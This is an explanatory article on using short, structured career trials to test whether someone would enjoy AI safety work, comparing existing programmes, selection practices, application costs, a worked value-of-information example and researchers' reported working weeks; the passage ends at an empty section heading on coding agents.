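# Short career trials in AI safety: testing in a few weeks whether someone would enjoy alignment work

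## What a career trial is, and which programmes can serve as one

AI safety is the field concerned with keeping advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from causing serious harm. Its technical researchers study how AI systems behave, build tests for dangerous abilities and work on alignment, the problem of making systems pursue the aims their designers intended. Others work on laws and company rules, or run the research organisations. According to *AI safety technical research*, a career review by the non-profit advisory service 80,000 Hours, some entrants need several years to build the skills, though exceptional people have moved from other quantitative fields in less than one. The vast majority of those who lead research have a PhD.

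A career trial is a short, structured set of realistic tasks that someone does to decide whether to pursue a line of work. In AI safety, it might mean spending a few weeks reproducing a small experiment, reading papers and drafting a research plan, preferably with comments from someone who does the job. A well-founded decision not to pursue the work is as good a result as a decision to continue.

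A career trial fits the wider career advice to start with the tests that take the least time. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* suggests a few hours of reading first, then conversations with people in the field, then a project of one to four weeks, and only then an internship or degree lasting two to 24 months. A career trial corresponds to the project. Four weeks of full-time work is about 160 hours, which is a useful upper limit because several AI safety programmes that people recommend as a way to "test your fit" run for longer.

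### What separates a trial from its neighbours

An introductory course mainly teaches ideas. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, a free-to-start online course from a training non-profit, covers how developers train safer models and test for danger, and how researchers try to understand a model's internal workings. The listed times, excluding the first unit, add up to about 14 hours. In the last unit participants choose a focus and write a one-pager, so the course leads up to a decision. But someone can finish it knowing the arguments well and still not know whether they would enjoy tasks such as finding out why a training run failed.

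A training bootcamp teaches skills. The best-known one in technical safety is ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), which spends five full-time weeks in London on hands-on machine learning for future research engineers and independent researchers. Its exercises resemble parts of the job, so participants also learn something about whether they like the work. But the organisers have a different purpose, which can change what counts as success. ML4Good, which runs bootcamps of about eight days in several countries, chose that format after its founder had tried hackathons, talks and online courses, because it was the cheapest way he found to get people to commit to AI safety full-time. By that standard, a participant who leaves convinced that the work is not for them counts as a loss, although a career trial that led them to the same conclusion in eight days would have succeeded.

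Employers also use work samples. A hiring work test is a short, graded project that imitates the job. It is meant to help the employer choose, but candidates can learn from it too. One applicant to a charity reported that its work trial gave them a detailed feel for the role. 80,000 Hours suggests applying for many jobs as an experiment, reasoning that employers have seen more people succeed and fail than any applicant has. However, a candidate who wants the job has an incentive to hide boredom, perhaps even from themselves.

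At LASR Labs, a research fellowship in London, teams of three or four spend 13 weeks turning a question into a submitted paper under an experienced supervisor. Fellowships like this are the most realistic of these formats, because participants do the actual job. They are also a poor place for someone to find out that they dislike research, because a participant who realises this in week three still has ten weeks left and two or three teammates relying on the result.

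### The two parts of fit, and a third question

Fit is how well a person suits a kind of work. It includes both enjoyment (whether they would like the work) and aptitude (whether they would be good at it). Career advice sometimes uses the word for aptitude alone. 80,000 Hours, for example, defines personal fit as a person's expected performance compared with the typical person in the field. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Career choice framework*, which summarises an older version of 80,000 Hours' advice, lists job satisfaction and personal fit as separate factors. A reader who follows the advice to "test your fit" may therefore test their aptitude when they most want to know whether they would enjoy the work.

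In a few weeks, a person can probably learn more about whether they enjoy the work than about whether they are good at it. People tend to picture a career in terms of its image and status, but 80,000 Hours argues that satisfaction depends mostly on how engaging the work is from hour to hour, which a person can experience directly in a trial. Aptitude takes longer to show. 80,000 Hours passes on a rough test that Google DeepMind's safety team once gave for its research engineer role, which was whether someone could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in "a few hundred hours", already more than a month of full-time work.

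The two parts also affect each other. As 80,000 Hours points out, people can come to enjoy work as they gain expertise, so someone who hates the first fortnight may just hate being new to the work. This is a weakness of short trials that a longer trial would only partly fix.

People often treat a third question, whether they accept the case for the work, as part of fit. But someone may love studying the inner workings of neural networks and doubt that AI poses any great danger, or worry deeply about the danger and hate programming. The pseudonymous forum writer freedomandutility (2023) argued in *Test fit for roles / job types / work types, not cause areas* that students who take on research projects to test their fit for a cause are really testing their fit for a type of work. A person who dislikes laboratory work on pandemics will very likely dislike laboratory work on meat substitutes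 too. On this view, people should choose a cause mainly by weighing arguments about what matters most, and choose a role mainly by what they have enjoyed and done well.

The separation is imperfect. A reply to freedomandutility noted that drafting an international agreement to ban certain AI models and suing over animal welfare are both legal work, yet the daily tasks have little in common. Similarly, in AI safety, a person could dislike proving theorems about hypothetical systems and enjoy running experiments on existing ones. Still, the distinction is clear enough to be useful. Nobody can learn from four weeks of tasks whether the risk is real, and a participant who is undecided about that needs reading and argument instead. Entering the field does not settle the matter either. Its members disagree sharply about which approaches help, and 80,000 Hours warns recruits that some colleagues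 will probably think their work useless whatever they choose.

### The main roles

If fit attaches to kinds of work, a trial has to be a trial for some particular role. Four come up most often.

A research engineer builds and runs experiments, which involves a lot of programming and fixing things that break. A research scientist chooses the questions and designs the studies. The line between the two roles varies by organisation. 80,000 Hours makes a slightly different distinction, between contributors, who carry out research, and leads, who propose projects, manage a team and set its direction. Leads in experimental work program less and rely more on judging which questions are worth asking. Theoretical researchers, a smaller group, work mainly with mathematics and concepts and have fewer jobs to apply for.

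A governance researcher studies how laws, standards and company policies could reduce the risks from AI, and spends most of the day reading, writing and talking to officials or other experts. Operations staff handle a research group's hiring, money, events and offices. Nearly all the programmes below are for the technical roles, so someone drawn to operations will learn little from them except whether they like the people.

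### Where the proposal came from

Jonas Hallgren argued explicitly for trials of this kind in "EA Job Testing", posted on 8 February 2022 to the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. He complained that a community which valued evidence gave advice about careers but hardly ever tested them. He wanted a job-testing course to follow the eight-week career-planning course that 80,000 Hours already offered.

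In a forum discussion titled *Needed*, a software engineer two years out of college agreed that side projects were a sensible way to explore, but said that suitable ones were very hard to find in practice and that the standard advice gave little detail on how to find them.

Hallgren's four-week plan used AI safety as its example. In the first week, participants would guess how people in the field divide their hours and how much they would enjoy each activity, then compare their guesses with a real working day and try a first task. In the second week, they would repeat the exercise with tasks adjusted to what each person had learned. The third week would cover whatever the tasks had missed, such as working in a team, and the fourth would be for questions and reflection. He preferred facilitators who worked in the field, because participants cannot judge whether a task resembles a job they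 have never done. He leaned towards designing the course for the participants, as a "fun-o-meter", rather than to screen people for employers.

Part of his argument is out of date. He cited a correlation of 0.54 between work tests and job performance (0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one), the highest among the predictors on a list from 80,000 Hours. The current 80,000 Hours guide, drawing on a meta-analysis of hundreds of studies, gives 0.33 for work sample tests and 0.42 for structured interviews. This weakens the case for using a trial to measure aptitude. The case for using one to test enjoyment is largely unchanged, since none of these figures measures whether people liked the work.

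One reader of the post liked the idea but would not have signed up, because several weeks of homework with no reward at the end is a lot to ask of busy people. The reader suggested either making the course more intensive, with expert guidance and a closing event where participants meet employers and funders, or dropping most of the tasks and adding career planning to existing discussion courses. Today's longer programmes have mostly taken the first approach.

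Hallgren wrote that he was already working on a version for AI safety with some help from Training for Good, a training organisation that started in 2021. No record has turned up that this pilot ran. In November 2022 Training for Good published an account of its first year, in which it had tried about seven programmes and closed six. None was a job test for AI safety. The closest was a four-week course on planning a policy career, held in March 2022. The forum's collection of posts about Training for Good has no announcement or write-up of a pilot either. Hallgren is named in the acknowledgements of *Results from the language model hackathon*, but that was a research contest, and nothing connects it with the four-week plan.

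This is fairly good evidence that Training for Good never ran the course publicly. It is weaker evidence against a small private test, and the organisation mentioned one unannounced programme still in development. Either way, there are no results to learn from. The plan remains a sketch by someone who described himself as a budding researcher and said he had worked mostly alone.

### Programmes that could stand in for a trial

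Someone who wants a career trial now has to use a programme that exists for another purpose. The table below covers the main technical ones. Those not yet introduced are ARBOx, a bootcamp in Oxford; TARA, an Australian course that teaches ARENA's material on Saturdays; SPAR and AI Safety Camp, which both place people on part-time research projects; and MATS, a large mentored research fellowship.

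TARA and LASR Labs publish their terms in detail. The SPAR entry comes from a wiki page, *AI Safety Training Programs*, which wrongly describes LASR Labs as remote, so the entry may also contain errors. The lengths for ARBOx, AI Safety Camp and MATS are approximate, and anyone planning around them should check the current round. The cost column gives what organisers spend per person where that is known, and otherwise the terms for participants. A dash means no reliable figure was found.

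| Programme | Length | Weekly hours | Cost per participant | What a person can find out | Short enough for a trial? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact technical course | About 14 hours, plus the first unit | Varies | Free to start | Whether the ideas hold their interest | Yes, but mostly reading |
| BlueDot project sprint | – | – | – | Whether they like finishing a small project | Unclear |
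| Weekend hackathon | 2–3 days | One weekend | – | Whether they enjoy a quick burst of research in a team | Yes, though very short |
| ML4Good | About 8 days, plus 10–20 hours of preparation | Full-time | About €1,500 to run | Whether they like technical exercises and the people | Yes |
| ARBOx | About 2 weeks | Full-time | – | Whether they like concentrated machine-learning practice | Yes |
| ARENA (2026) | 5 weeks | Full-time | Organisers cover food, housing and travel | Whether they like research engineering day after day | Borderline |
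| TARA (2025) | 14 weeks | About 11 | About A$899 to run | Whether they like the same material alongside a job | By hours, yes; by calendar, no |
| SPAR | One semester | Part-time | – | Whether they like research alongside work or study | No |
| AI Safety Camp | About 3 months | Part-time | – | Whether they like research in a team under a lead | No |
| LASR Labs (2027) | 13 weeks | Full-time | £15,000 paid to the participant, plus food and flights | Whether they like taking a paper from question to submission | No |
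| MATS | About 10–12 weeks, with a possible extension | Full-time | – | Whether they like sustained research with a mentor | No |

Hackathons, ML4Good and ARBOx are the three formats that combine practical work with a length clearly under four weeks. Hackathons are the least demanding. *Join the interpretability research hackathon*, an announcement from 2022, invited teams of one to six, including people who could not code, to produce a short research report over a weekend for prizes of up to $1,000. A weekend is long enough to get a small but real result. At one language-model hackathon, 15 people completed seven projects, and one project found that GPT-3 gave less truthful answers when the prompt also told it to be friendly. But a weekend is too short to include the long middle of a project, after the novelty has gone and before anything works, which is a large part of what a prospective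 researcher needs to sample.

TARA is harder to classify as a short trial. Its first cohort, in Sydney and Melbourne, met on 14 Saturdays from 9:30 to 5:00 and studied for about 3 hours 25 minutes more in each non-project week. That comes to roughly 140 hours, less than a full-time month, and nobody had to leave a job to do it, but participants had to wait three months for an answer. The organisers spent A$18,880 on 21 participants and estimated that one more would have added about A$382. A paid team would spend more, because volunteers did much of the organising and the venues were free. ML4Good's cost per participant is its average budget, about €30,000, divided by a typical group of 20. Costs vary with the country, and it has run an eight-day bootcamp for 20 people on €22,000.

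The research programmes are too long for a first trial. *What training programs and courses are available for AI safety?* describes AI Safety Camp as connecting participants with a team and a research lead for a shared project, so a person who dropped out early would leave the team short-handed. MATS is a bigger commitment still, and 36 scholars stayed on for the extension after one of its 2024 rounds. These programmes make sense for someone who has already tried the work and liked it. LASR Labs gives participants a first week to examine several possible projects before joining a team, but by then they have moved to London.

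Instead of joining a programme, a person can run a small project alone at modest cost. BlueDot Impact reported giving 77 small grants worth just over $50,000, an average of about $650, mostly to its own participants and facilitators. Most of the grants paid for computing and model access for people testing models, training small ones or repeating published safety research, typically at a few hundred dollars each. A solo project can be any length, and nobody grades it. But it has no equivalent of Hallgren's facilitator, someone from the field who can tell the participant whether a dull week was bad luck or a fair picture of the job.

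## Deciding what the trial must settle and who should take it

Participants may use the result of a career trial to decide whether to change careers, and employers may use it to decide whom to hire. Hallgren leaned towards serving only participants, with his "fun-o-meter", but he also seriously considered serving employers. The choice affects how honestly people behave during the trial and who should get a place.

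### Whether employers should see the result

If nobody outside the trial sees the result, participants can safely admit that the papers bored them, pick the task they expect to be worst at, or stop after ten days. Hallgren also expected a trial without judgement to appeal more to both participants and facilitators.

Sharing the result with employers also has advantages. An organisation that has watched someone work for four weeks knows things about them that a CV leaves out. The prospect of a job gives busy people a reason to finish. Sharing results also helps to justify the facilitators' time, since guiding a trial takes researchers away from their own research. Participants may want an assessment of their ability as well, because enjoying alignment research is of little use if nobody will hire them to do it. But it is unclear how well a few weeks' performance predicts later performance,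 and Hallgren thought employers might find it too unreliable to use.

The main objection is that people behave differently when a job depends on it. Suppose a participant spends the second week working out why a model will not train, and hates it. In a private trial they can say so, and the facilitator can tell them whether the job is usually like that. If the facilitator might recommend them to an employer, they have a reason to say they found it absorbing. They also have a reason to choose tasks they already do well and to stay up late polishing the output, which gives them a false picture of an ordinary week. In Hallgren's plan, each week's tasks depend on what participants reported about the week before, so the error would carry into later weeks. Someone could finish with a good reference and still not know whether they would like the job.

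Hallgren linked this risk to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people have something to gain from scoring well on it. He raised the possibility of screening participants secretly but did not settle whether it was worth the risk. It is probably a bad idea, because participants would have good grounds to object, and once word got out, every later cohort would assume someone was watching.

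There is little direct evidence on whether people feign enthusiasm in AI safety trials. The closest comes from ML4Good, which used to select participants from a written form alone. Carolina Oliveira, then on its staff, told Gaspar in an interview that applicants can use language models to fake motivation on a form, so the organisers added a conversation of about 15 minutes. This is evidence about how applicants present themselves to get in, not about whether they would hide boredom once there, although the incentive is similar.

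Even without formal screening, participants would feel some pressure to impress. Hallgren wanted facilitators who work in the field, and a participant may well hope to work with them one day. As a compromise, facilitators could comment on ability in private, and participants could decide after the trial whether to show anyone their work. Employers would learn less than from a ranked list, but participants would find out more reliably whether they like the work, which is why they came.

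### Working out what a trial is worth

The value of information is what someone can expect to gain by learning something before making a decision. A trial has value in this sense only if at least one possible result would change what the person does next. How much value it has depends on what they believed beforehand, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose that switching to AI safety is worth +100 to someone if the work suits them and −60 if it does not, while staying in their present career is worth 0. The units can stand for whatever the person cares about. Let *p* be the chance, in their own estimate, that the work suits them. With no trial, the expected value of switching is

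100*p* − 60(1 − *p*)

which is above zero when *p* is more than 37.5%. Now suppose the person can take a trial first. It comes out positive for 80% of people who suit the work and for 30% of people who do not. The value of the trial, before subtracting its cost, is

P(positive) × max(0, value of switching after a positive result)
+ P(negative) × max(0, value of switching after a negative result)
− max(0, value of switching with no trial)

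P means "the probability of", and max(0, …) means the larger of zero and the other number. Each maximum includes zero because the person can always stay put, which is worth 0.

Take someone who starts at 40%.

1. With no trial, switching is worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 60 = 4, so they would switch, though only just.
2. The chance of a positive result is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.32 + 0.18 = 0.5.
3. After a positive result, the chance that the work suits them is 0.32 ÷ 0.5 = 64%. Switching is then worth 0.64 × 100 − 0.36 × 60 = 42.4, so they switch.
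4. After a negative result, which also has a chance of 0.5, the chance that the work suits them is 0.08 ÷ 0.5 = 16%. Switching is then worth 0.16 × 100 − 0.84 × 60 = −34.4, so they stay and get 0.
5. The expected value with the trial is 0.5 × 42.4 + 0.5 × 0 = 21.2. Subtracting the original 4 leaves 17.2.

This person would have switched anyway, so a positive result changes nothing. The entire 17.2 comes from the half of cases in which a negative result leads them to stay and avoid an expected loss of 34.4.

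The trial is worth nothing to someone who starts at 90% or 10%, because neither result would change their decision. Without a trial, switching is worth 84 to the person who starts at 90%. A negative result lowers the chance that the work suits them to 72%, but switching is still worth 55.2, so they would switch anyway. The person who starts at 10% would stay if they had no trial, and a positive result raises their estimate to only about 23%, which is too low to justify switching.

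| Chance beforehand that the work suits them | Best choice with no trial | After a positive result | After a negative result | Value of the trial before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Stay (0) | Stay | Stay | 0 |
| 20% | Stay (0) | Switch | Stay | 1.6 |
| 40% | Switch (4) | Switch | Stay | 17.2 |
| 60% | Switch (36) | Switch | Stay | 4.8 |
| 90% | Switch (84) | Switch | Switch | 0 |

With these numbers, the trial has some value for anyone whose starting estimate is between about 18% and 68%. If taking the trial lowers the payoff by 10 units, it is worthwhile only between about 29% and 52%. The exact limits mean little because the payoffs are invented, but other plausible payoffs would give the same general pattern, with the trial most useful to people who are nearly indifferent between switching and staying.

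The example also shows roughly how much value a trial loses when it is used for screening. Suppose participants who dislike the work hide it, even from themselves, so that 60% of unsuited people get a positive result instead of 30%. For the person who starts at 40%, the value of the trial falls from 17.2 to 6.4. If unsuited people got a positive result as often as suited people did, the trial would have no value.

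### Selecting people who are undecided

Most selectors like enthusiastic applicants. Hallgren pointed out that enthusiasm may be a poor guide to who would benefit from a trial, since a very excited applicant may enter the field regardless. He suggested an uncertainty filter, which would give places to people who are unsure about entering the field, because what they learn from the trial matters more to them.

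80,000 Hours' *Career exploration* similarly says that a path is most worth trying if it might be a lot better than the person's current best guess, if they are very unsure about it, and if they can learn about it fairly quickly. It says that a corporate job such as consulting, which often tempts undecided people, may build useful skills but often teaches them little about their long-term path, because they are already fairly certain that the job is not for them. A keen applicant to an AI safety bootcamp may also learn little about their path, because they are already fairly certain that alignment work is for them. They may still have excellent reasons to go, such as gaining skills, friends and a reference, but these don't depend on the bootcamp being a test.

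One case study on the same page fits this reasoning less well. Jess, a maths and philosophy graduate, worked in finance for several months even though she did not expect to enjoy it. She did not enjoy it, and felt confident in ruling it out. By the arithmetic above, she learned little from those months unless there had been a fair chance that she would like the work. Perhaps there was, or perhaps the confidence was valuable in itself, since someone who keeps wondering about an abandoned option may find it hard to commit to another.

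An uncertainty filter could be two questions on the application form: "What will you do over the next year if you do not take the trial?" and "What could happen in the trial that would make you do something else?" The second resembles a step in 80,000 Hours' process in which people ask what information would most change how they rank their options. Applicants who cannot think of anything that would change their plans probably do not need the trial.

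To answer the same questions, the applicant must say what the trial has to settle. "Is AI safety for me?" is too broad, because fit depends on the kind of work. Four weeks of tasks can help to answer a narrower question, such as "Should I apply for research engineer jobs this autumn or stay in my present job?" Someone who is certain about the field but torn between research engineering and governance research would also pass the filter, provided that the trial lets them try both.

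The filter can fail because applicants can fake doubt as easily as enthusiasm, and will have a motive to if the place is valuable enough. This is another reason not to attach a job to it. People also misjudge how sure they should be. A student who puts their chances of suiting the work at 90% after reading a few blog posts may be closer to 50%, and organisers may feel that a trial would help. But if the student believes their own estimate, an ordinary bad month will not change their mind. A negative result would do so only if it were at least 15 times as common among people who do not suit the work as among people who do, and in the example it is 3.5 times as common.

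Organisers also cannot ignore ability. A participant who has never programmed will mainly learn from a week of machine-learning experiments that they cannot program. Hallgren's form would have asked about mathematics, computer science and past projects. For a career trial, it makes sense to use the answers to check that applicants can attempt the tasks, and then to choose among those who can according to how undecided they are.

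### How existing programmes choose people

The larger programmes mostly select applicants for ability and commitment. ARENA received 571 applications for its eighth round, held in May and June 2026, and 27 people started, fewer than one in 20 applicants. Its report gives the number of offers as 30 in the summary and 35 in the main text. The second figure fits better because, according to the main text, eight of those selected dropped out before the start.

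ARENA selects applicants mainly on how likely they are to pursue AI safety rather than AI development in general, and on technical aptitude, especially in Python. The first criterion tends to favour people who are already fairly sure they want to work in AI safety over those who are undecided. Applicants also take a coding test and an interview, and the organisers say the programme is not truly entry-level. Eight of the 26 people who finished had come from AI safety jobs or fellowships, and six already had offers of full-time jobs in the field before the programme began, so those six had little left to decide about whether to enter it.

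Before ARENA began, participants rated their confidence that AI safety was the right field for them at 7.4 out of 10 on average. This suggests that ARENA selects mostly people who are leaning towards yes, although several of them could still have been quite unsure. A rating out of ten is not a probability, but if 7.4 meant a 74% chance, the average participant would fall just outside the range in which the example trial has any value.

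ML4Good is less competitive. A typical round attracts 130 to 150 applications. The organisers interview about 40 people and accept about 20, or roughly one applicant in seven. Oliveira told Gaspar that the interviewers care about technical background, but even more about motivation, plans and intentions. This is sensible for a programme that exists to get people into the field, but awkward for applicants who have no plans yet and hope to form some.

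Applicants to TARA's first cohort had the best odds of admission. According to TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline*, the organisers admitted 21 of 46 applicants based on written applications, without interviews. They asked for a deposit of A$150 and returned A$165 to everyone who attended at least ten of the 14 Saturdays and completed a project. A deposit is a reasonable way to reduce dropouts from a course, but it would work slightly against the purpose of a career trial, because a participant who discovers in week four that they hate the work should feel free to leave.

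TARA may become harder to get into. The organisers wanted more applicants so they could be more selective, and were considering coding tests and interviews. An opportunities-board listing, *Technical Alignment Research Accelerator*, gives testing one's fit as one reason to join, but describes the programme as help for strong Python programmers who want to move into technical AI safety. But growth has kept some places available. *Yanni Kyriacos's Quick takes* (Kyriacos, 2026) announced that TARA had accepted about 75 people across six cities for its first round of the year and had room for nine more after the original deadline. For the second round, TARA (2026) named 12 target cities and planned to run in those with the most and strongest applicants.

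Competition for the research fellowships is much stiffer. The summer 2026 round of MATS had about 2,200 applicants and made 120 offers, according to an unsigned analysis of its selection (2026). A commenter on *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* wrote that more and more MATS mentors care mainly about whether someone can carry out research, usually in machine learning. Beginners sometimes get in. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026) is by someone who had no machine-learning experience on their CV and won a place with OpenAI's safety team for the autumn round.

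Selection on ability causes two problems for someone who only wants to find out whether they would like the work. They are likely to lose the place to a more experienced applicant, who may need the answer less, and the rejection tells them almost nothing about whether they would enjoy the work, since it mostly reflects who else applied. The forum post *Can/should we define quick tests of personal skill* objects to similar advice from career advisers, who often tell people to test their fit by seeing whether they can get into a certain job or graduate school, because by the time someone has the answer, it is late to change direction. The post proposes a series of tests instead, starting with ones that take little time and effort and moving up to more demanding ones.

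The Sydney AI Safety Fellowship for early 2026 comes closer to Hallgren's filter. It was open to people still choosing between AI safety and something else, and its organisers expected it to suit people willing to change course. They were less likely to take applicants who had already settled on a path, unless the plan was novel. But they wanted more than a vague interest, and expected applicants to know the core ideas of AI safety and the basics of machine learning. The weekly timetable comes to 13 to 18 hours, or roughly 90 to 125 hours over the seven-week main programme, which is within the 160 hours of a full-time month.

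### The cost of applying and taking part

Applying can take up a good part of the time that a trial would. An applicant who blogs as yeedrag logged the hours spent on seven AI safety programmes, including tests and interviews:

| Programme | Hours | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 22 | Rejected after a work test |
| Astra, an in-person fellowship | 17.5 | Offer, accepted |
| SPAR | 9 | Offer, after an initial rejection |
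| LASR Labs | 4 | Withdrew before the final interview |
| MARS, a mostly online research programme | 4 | Rejected in the second round |
| ERA, an in-person fellowship | 3.5 | Offer |
| CHAI, a research internship | 3 | Still waiting |

The applications took yeedrag, an unusually successful applicant, about 61 hours in total, counting only once a two-hour coding test used for both MATS and Astra. That is more than a third of a full-time month. MATS advertised its summer 2026 application as taking one to two hours, but the figures are not directly comparable because yeedrag seems to have applied to an earlier round and counted the later stages. People who reach those stages can expect to spend far more than an afternoon.

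Some of these hours are themselves a small sample of the work. Astra's research assessment, for example, gave yeedrag five hours to form hypotheses on a set topic, run experiments and prepare a presentation. But someone competing for a place will find it hard to notice whether they are enjoying the work.

Applying to more projects may improve someone's chance of getting a place. At SPAR, people who applied to one or two projects in autumn 2025 had a 13% chance of getting into at least one, compared with 20% for those who applied to three to five and 33% for those who applied to six to ten. People who applied to more projects may also have been stronger or keener, so the gap probably overstates the effect of extra applications. Someone who is undecided is also unlikely to write ten applications.

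For people with good jobs, lost income can matter more than the hours. Pivotal, a research fellowship that accepts roughly 3.5% of applicants, offers a calculator for estimating the value of applying in *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance Rate Fellowship*. It adds the fellowship's pay to its other value to the applicant, subtracts the income they would give up, and multiplies the result by their chance of getting in. It then adds £10 for what they learn by applying and subtracts the cost of their time.

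In one of its examples, an undergraduate has a 2% chance of acceptance and would give up £3,000 of part-time earnings for a £7,500 stipend and other benefits worth £8,000. Applying takes four hours of their time, valued at £80, so the application is worth 0.02 × £12,500 + £10 − £80 = £180. An early-career professional has a 10% chance but would give up £16,000 for the same stipend and other benefits worth £10,000, and applying takes three hours, valued at £180. Despite the better odds, their application is worth 0.1 × £1,500 + £10 − £180 = −£20.

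The same page describes a person who should probably not apply. They have a 1% chance, value their time at £100 an hour, have a very strong alternative job and are unsure whether they want a career in AI safety. Being unsure counts against them because the calculator has no separate entry for the value of finding out, during the fellowship, whether they want the career. The £10 covers only what they learn from the application itself. An undecided person using the calculator would have to add their own figure for the value of finding out, which for some people might be the largest number in the sum.

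An applicant who replied to the same post thought it understated the downsides of applying. They argued that many people already make as many applications as they have energy for, so a long shot takes the place of an application with better odds. In their own experience, rejections usually came without feedback, and a string of them was demoralising. The organisers agreed about the psychological toll and suggested accounting for it by putting a higher price on one's time, perhaps £200 an hour for someone who finds applying very unpleasant.

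Some fellowships reduce the loss of income by paying well. MATS (2026) offered its autumn fellows $5,000 a month plus housing, meals and travel. But few undecided people will win such a place, and the Sydney fellowship, which welcomed them, provided no stipend or accommodation. Leaving home is another obstacle. Manifund's *Help launch the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA)*, a funding proposal, argued that ARENA was out of reach for most people in Australia and New Zealand because it meant moving overseas and taking a long break from work. Even a short absence is risky for some people. 80,000 Hours warns that academia is hard to re-enter after leaving the standard track, so a postdoctoral researcher would do better to try a few weeks of tasks during a holiday than to resign first.

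A trial that leads to no job and pays no stipend would avoid the competition, but it would need another way to attract people. The objection to weeks of unrewarded homework came from only one reader, but it is serious because that reader liked Hallgren's idea.

In the reader's more intensive version, the expert guidance would make a trial more attractive and more accurate, but the closing event with employers and funders would undo some of that. Participants who expect to present to employers in week four will start preparing in week one, under the pressure to perform that a private trial avoids. Organisers could keep the expert guidance and leave out the event.

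A lighter version, such as the reader's discussion course with career planning added, takes less time but gives the participant less information. The first two steps that 80,000 Hours recommends are lighter still, with two to five hours of reading and two to 20 hours of conversations with people in the field, or at most 25 hours in total. If these steps gave a positive result for 70% of people who suit the work and 40% of those who do not, they would be worth 9.6 units to the person who starts at 40%. That is more than half the value of the full trial for less than a sixth of its 160 hours. These accuracy figures are invented too, but they show why it makes sense to begin with the lighter version and go on to four weeks of tasks only if the answer is still unclear.

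The reader also considered asking employers to improve their work trials. A paid work trial solves the problem of lost income, and its tasks come from a real job. But only applicants who have done well in earlier rounds get one, and they take it while trying to get hired.

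## Comparing expected work with actual work

Someone deciding whether to leave a job for alignment research is comparing work they know with work they have mostly imagined. If they are wrong about the new work, they might turn down something they would have liked, or give up a good job for one that isn't what they expected. Hallgren's plan in *EA Job Testing* opens with an exercise that can catch such mistakes early, in which participants compare their guesses about the job with reality.

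### Filling in the sheet

The exercise works for one role at a time, because a research engineer and a governance researcher have very different weeks.

1. List the main activities and write down how many hours each would take in an ordinary 40-hour week.
2. Rate how enjoyable each activity would be, from 0 to 10. Do this before seeing any real schedule, so that there is an honest record of the guess.
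3. Look at a real working week, preferably with the person who worked it.
4. Correct the hours.
5. Discuss the surprises with a facilitator, including what now looks more or less appealing.
6. Do some tasks from the job, then rate the activities again.

Hallgren suggested showing participants a day of a researcher's work. A week is safer, because many researchers keep some days for meetings and others for uninterrupted work. He proposed only a discussion after the tasks, but a second set of ratings makes it easier to see what has changed.

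The sheet below is an invented example for someone who pictures research as mostly reading and thinking.

| Activity | Expected hours | Expected enjoyment | Corrected hours | Enjoyment after trying the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Generating ideas | 12 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Coding and experiments | 10 | 5 | 18 | 7 |
| Writing | 4 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Meetings | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
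| Total hours, or average enjoyment per hour | 40 | 6.45 | 40 | About 6.4 |

To get the average, multiply each activity's hours by its rating, add up the results and divide by 40. With the expected hours and ratings, this gives

(10 × 6 + 12 × 9 + 10 × 5 + 4 × 6 + 4 × 4) ÷ 40 = 258 ÷ 40 = 6.45.

Correcting the hours while keeping the original ratings gives

(6 × 6 + 3 × 9 + 18 × 5 + 7 × 6 + 6 × 4) ÷ 40 = 219 ÷ 40 ≈ 5.5.

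The participant then tries some coding, finds it more absorbing than expected and raises its rating from 5 to 7. The total rises to 255 and the average to about 6.4.

The average is almost back where it began, but the points now come from different tasks. Generating ideas contributed 108 of the 258 points at the start and contributes only 27 of 255 at the end, while coding now contributes 126. Someone who stopped after correcting the hours would have concluded that the job was about a point worse than they had imagined. Someone who tried the coding tasks without correcting the hours would have reached an average of 6.95, which is too high. Both the hours and the ratings can be wrong, and their errors can move the average in opposite directions.

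The corrected hours also show which ratings are worth checking. With 18 hours of coding, a one-point error in the coding rating changes the average by 0.45, while the same error in the rating for generating ideas changes it by less than 0.08. This participant should therefore spend most of the trial coding, even though they were most excited about the ideas.

The average counts the eighteenth hour of coding the same as the first, though some people enjoy ten hours a week of something and are sick of it by eighteen. It also means little without a comparison. A score of 6.4 is attractive to someone whose present job scores 4 but not to someone whose job scores 7.5, so it makes sense to fill in a second sheet for the present job.

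### What researchers' weeks have looked like

The best-known accounts of working days in AI safety come from Nonlinear, an organisation that interviewed ten researchers about what they did all day and which parts they liked and disliked. The interviews were about a year old when Nonlinear published them, and one dates from early 2022. Their descriptions of programming, at least, are now out of date, but they show how much the hours vary between people.

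Alex Turner, who had moved from mathematical theory towards experiments, described experimental days with about six hours of coding, one of reading and one or two of conversation. Five such days would include 30 hours of coding, far more than the 18 in the corrected sheet. On his theory days, he divided his time fairly evenly between reading, writing and thinking. Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, spent about half his time alone or working closely with one other person, and the other half in larger group settings such as project discussions and reading groups. Justin Shovelain, who ran a strategy research organisation called Convergence, spent about one day a week reading, one day on emails, grants and paperwork, one or two days talking to people, and one and a half to two days thinking, alone or with a colleague.

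Ethan Perez described his work by project rather than by week. He spent about a month working out what to do, one to six months getting experiments to work, and about another month on final experiments and writing. By those figures, choosing the project took between an eighth and a third of the time. A visitor in the first month would have seen a lot of reading and conversation, but a few months later would probably have seen him programming, running experiments overnight and deciding each morning what to try next.

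Researchers' complaints about their work are as useful as their schedules. Scott Emmons disliked the small details of finishing a project, such as fixing font sizes on figures and keeping settings consistent across experiments. William Saunders, then at OpenAI, enjoyed generating ideas but not choosing between them, and became anxious when a project was stuck. John Wentworth also disliked being stuck for a long time, though he found this hard to separate from the pleasure of working on an interesting problem. None of this would appear on a sheet that lists only activities. Participants should ask researchers about these frustrations directly, and perhaps ask how many hours of the past week they spent stuck.

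Nonlinear warned that its ten researchers were not a random sample and that survivorship bias could affect the results. The interviews missed people who had tried alignment research, hated it and left. A trial participant who worries about disliking the work could learn a lot from one of those people, if they can find one.

### How coding agents have changed the week

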